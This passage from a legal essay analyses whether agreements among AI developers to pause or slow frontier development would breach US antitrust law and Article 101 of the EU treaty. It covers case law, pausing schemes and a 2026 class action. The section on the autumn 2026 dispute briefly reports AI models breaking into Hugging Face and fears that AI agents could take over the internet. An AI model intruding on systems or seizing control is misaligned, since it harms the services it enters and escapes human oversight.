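One case gives some support to the idea that a fair hearing might cure the problem. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on private telephone wires to members of the New York Stock Exchange. In 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect him and would not tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that such a collective refusal to deal would ordinarily be illegal per se. But Congress had made stock exchanges responsible for regulating their members, so the Exchange could have defended an order that served that purpose. It lost because it had given Silver no notice of the charges and no chance to answer them.

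*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) made clear that the statute was essential to that reasoning. About a hundred office-supply shops bought stock through a cooperative, which expelled one of them without notice or a hearing. No statute required the cooperative to regulate anyone. The Court held that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal per se, and that a hearing could not have saved an expulsion that was otherwise illegal per se. It looked instead at whether the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed to compete. Nobody had shown that it did, so the rule of reason applied.

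The legal risk grows with the severity of the sanction. If an association of developers expels D from its meetings, D loses some useful advice but can still train and sell models, so the expulsion is probably lawful. If the association includes the largest cloud companies and expulsion also cuts D off from their computers, the case looks much more like the boycotts that courts condemn outright. A fair hearing makes a wrong verdict less likely, but it doesn't give the association the kind of legal authority that Congress gave the Exchange.

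### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead recounts. The Court did not deny the danger of bad engineering, but it reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so anyone who thinks competition too dangerous for an industry should take the argument to Congress. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about payments to college athletes, a unanimous Court again refused to excuse an agreement between competitors on the ground that it served an important social aim.

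Developers therefore cannot defend a pause by saying that the race is dangerous, although that is the main reason to pause. They would need to argue that the agreement improves competition. This is easy to argue for a shared test, which helps a hospital compare two models, but much harder for a six-month halt in training.

Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. He does not advise companies to count on it. A developer's lawyer has to consider years of litigation as well as the chance of winning.

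### Standards that keep products off the market

A safety standard nearly always excludes something. In a 1961 case, a manufacturer of gas heaters complained that the American Gas Association had refused its product a seal of approval and that the gas companies in the association would not supply gas to heaters without one. It alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed. A certifier that refused to certify D and cloud companies that hosted only certified models would be in nearly the same position as the association and its gas companies.

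Courts have since become much friendlier to standards, according to *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026) by Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading scholar of American competition law. He says that they now judge genuine standard-setting under the rule of reason and nearly always uphold it. His main example is *Eliason*, an appeals court decision about a private foundation's standards for commercial refrigerators. A manufacturer whose design had failed the standards could win only by showing that the foundation had discriminated against it or that the whole scheme was manifestly unreasonable and anticompetitive.

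*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows the limits of this tolerance. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many governments adopt as law. When it considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring, manufacturers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a plastic-pipe manufacturer $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law triples. The Supreme Court rejected the steel companies' defence that they had only been trying to influence legislation, which the Sherman Act does not forbid. It observed that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. Such agreements may still help buyers if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps members from using them against competitors.

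The standards body can be liable too. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), people linked to a manufacturer used an engineering society's name to suggest that a competitor's boiler device was unsafe, and the Supreme Court held the society responsible. An AI certifier that borrowed testers from rivals of the developer it was testing, as INPO borrows inspectors from other nuclear plants, would run a similar risk.

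Hovenkamp says that members of a standards organisation may agree not to deploy a product that the organisation has identified as unsafe. But he expects courts to reject a bare agreement to restrain innovation, unless the threat is very great, because companies that jointly decide how much to innovate will choose the most profitable amount. The main question is then whether a given pause counts as a safety standard or a bare restraint, which depends partly on how the pause is designed.

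### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the most detailed design in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). As Felstead summarises it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and does not publish related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
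4. Researchers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

| Version | What each developer promises | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though it may face public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
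| Shared auditor | It promises the auditor to pause when its own model or another developer's fails | In between; the rule of reason might apply |
| Formal agreement | It promises the other developers to have its models tested, report failures and pause | Considerable; a court may find it illegal per se |
| Legal requirement | Nothing; it obeys the law | None |

The voluntary version is safe only if each developer acts independently. An agreement does not have to be signed, and a private assurance from one chief executive to another could be enough. Even a promise in a company's own charter can cause trouble. OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent,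 and the two companies would then have an agreement not to compete.

With a shared auditor, developers sign separate contracts and don't need to speak to each other. Their lawyers could stress that the auditor is independent and that the tests leave it no discretion. The lawyers could also compare the developers to a sports league, but the comparison is weak. Teams must agree on rules before they have any matches to sell, which is why the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule in a 1984 case about televised college football. Developers already sell models without a pausing scheme.

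E's promise is the most troublesome. If D's model fails and D holds it back, D is like a manufacturer keeping a substandard refrigerator out of the shops. But if E must also hold back a model that has not failed any test, E's customers lose it because of a fault in D's. The developers could lower this risk by having the auditor test E's model quickly and pausing it only if it fails too. The public would then be somewhat less protected, because E could keep training during the test.

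A formal agreement is the version most likely to last, but also the most likely to be illegal. It would also need a penalty. If the members fined D under the contract, a court would have to find the contract lawful before enforcing the fine. If they cut off D's access to computers instead, they would be boycotting D as well as restricting output.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

These questions became urgent on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. His plan had three steps:

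1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic committed to do whatever the others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Even if an agency promised not to sue, private plaintiffs still could unless Congress stopped them.

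Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI business and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, according to the later complaint. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026) gives this sequence in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

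Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to put an antitrust exemption for AI into the annual defence bill. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history work together free of competition law.

On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in northern California. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business agreed to improve their products more slowly, leaving subscribers with less for their money. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down alone and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer argues that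 private deals between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite the request for a waiver as a sign that Amodei and the others knew their actions were legally risky.

The complaint is clever but perhaps not strong. A chief executive who agrees that AI should slow down has stated an opinion, and nobody named a date, a limit or a penalty. Lehane's remark is better evidence because it shows that the companies were cooperating, but they could have been comparing safety tests. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies did slow down and that subscribers lost something as a result. Emails or meeting notes could provide stronger evidence if the case gets far enough for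 the plaintiffs to demand them. News coverage up to early December mentions no ruling.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits. By early October the Trump administration had rejected the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, a phrase suggesting that established companies wanted to protect themselves from newcomers.

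On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of competition experts on whether developers need special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and did not want agencies or courts to weigh safety against competition.

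At the end of the month, Amodei shifted his emphasis to legislation and unilateral action, which both avoid section 1. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI's ability to improve itself, and describes steps that Anthropic was already taking alone. Amodei also disclosed a delay in training, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

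### The fear of a cartel and the fear of lost cooperation

A slowdown could be very profitable for leading developers, who spend heavily on each new model largely because their rivals do. If all of them waited a year, they could save much of that money while subscribers kept paying for the old models. Even developers who sincerely believed in the danger might choose a longer pause than safety required. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) takes the harsher view that the request for an exemption from competition law is a ruse.

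But fear of a lawsuit can stop cooperation that a court would have allowed. Felstead thinks developers could probably test one another's models, share incident reports and build common evaluations without serious legal trouble. A cautious lawyer may still advise against even these, since the benefits go mainly to the public while the company would pay the damages. The *Buist* plaintiffs' use of the waiver request may make this worse, because companies now have a reason not to ask whether a plan is lawful.

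Companies have still cooperated. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, though only on models already available to the public. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, has an information-sharing agreement. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, also argues that there is more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. There is therefore little evidence that competition law is preventing ordinary safety work, but it is a much more plausible obstacle to a binding pause.

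The experts' favourite remedy is guidance, which would help most with ordinary safety work. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. The old guidelines offered a safe zone to partners with no more than 20 per cent of a market, or to research projects with at least three independent rivals, so they would have done little for the leading developers. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Neither guidance nor an advance review would have prevented the September suit, which private plaintiffs brought.

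Congress could protect companies more firmly. An existing law guarantees that courts will judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government in advance. It does not cover agreements that restrict the sale of products, so it would probably not cover a pause. Felstead suggests adding an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. Congress could also follow a 2015 law that exempts companies from competition law when they exchange information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models, which would also cover "assistance" with preventing them. That word would need a careful definition, or D's rivals might claim they were assisting one another by agreeing not to compete.

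A narrow exemption for sharing information seems worth having, because a mistake would do consumers little harm. An exemption for pauses seems harder to justify. If Congress can agree on when rivals may stop one another's products, it can write the same conditions into a duty that applies to every developer, including those that would refuse to join a private agreement. A public body would then decide when the pause ended.

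### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An agreement to limit output would normally restrict competition by its object, much as it would be illegal per se in the United States. But under European law the companies can defend any such agreement by proving four things: it brings economic or technical progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is indispensable, and substantial competition remains. The last condition would be particularly hard to meet if all the leading developers joined a pause. The EU also exempts many joint research agreements in advance. For an illegal agreement, the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

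European courts have been somewhat more willing to consider aims other than competition. They have accepted that a professional body may restrict its members, or a sports federation may punish doping, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this reasoning does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition. The reasoning would therefore help an AI standards body more than it would help developers who had simply agreed to stop development.

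European law is no more permissive about private punishment. Three Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency dealer that competed with them, and later argued that Akcenta had been operating in Slovakia without the licence it needed. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that the alleged lack of a licence did not excuse the banks. It said that public authorities are responsible for making companies obey the law, and that the banks could have complained to them.
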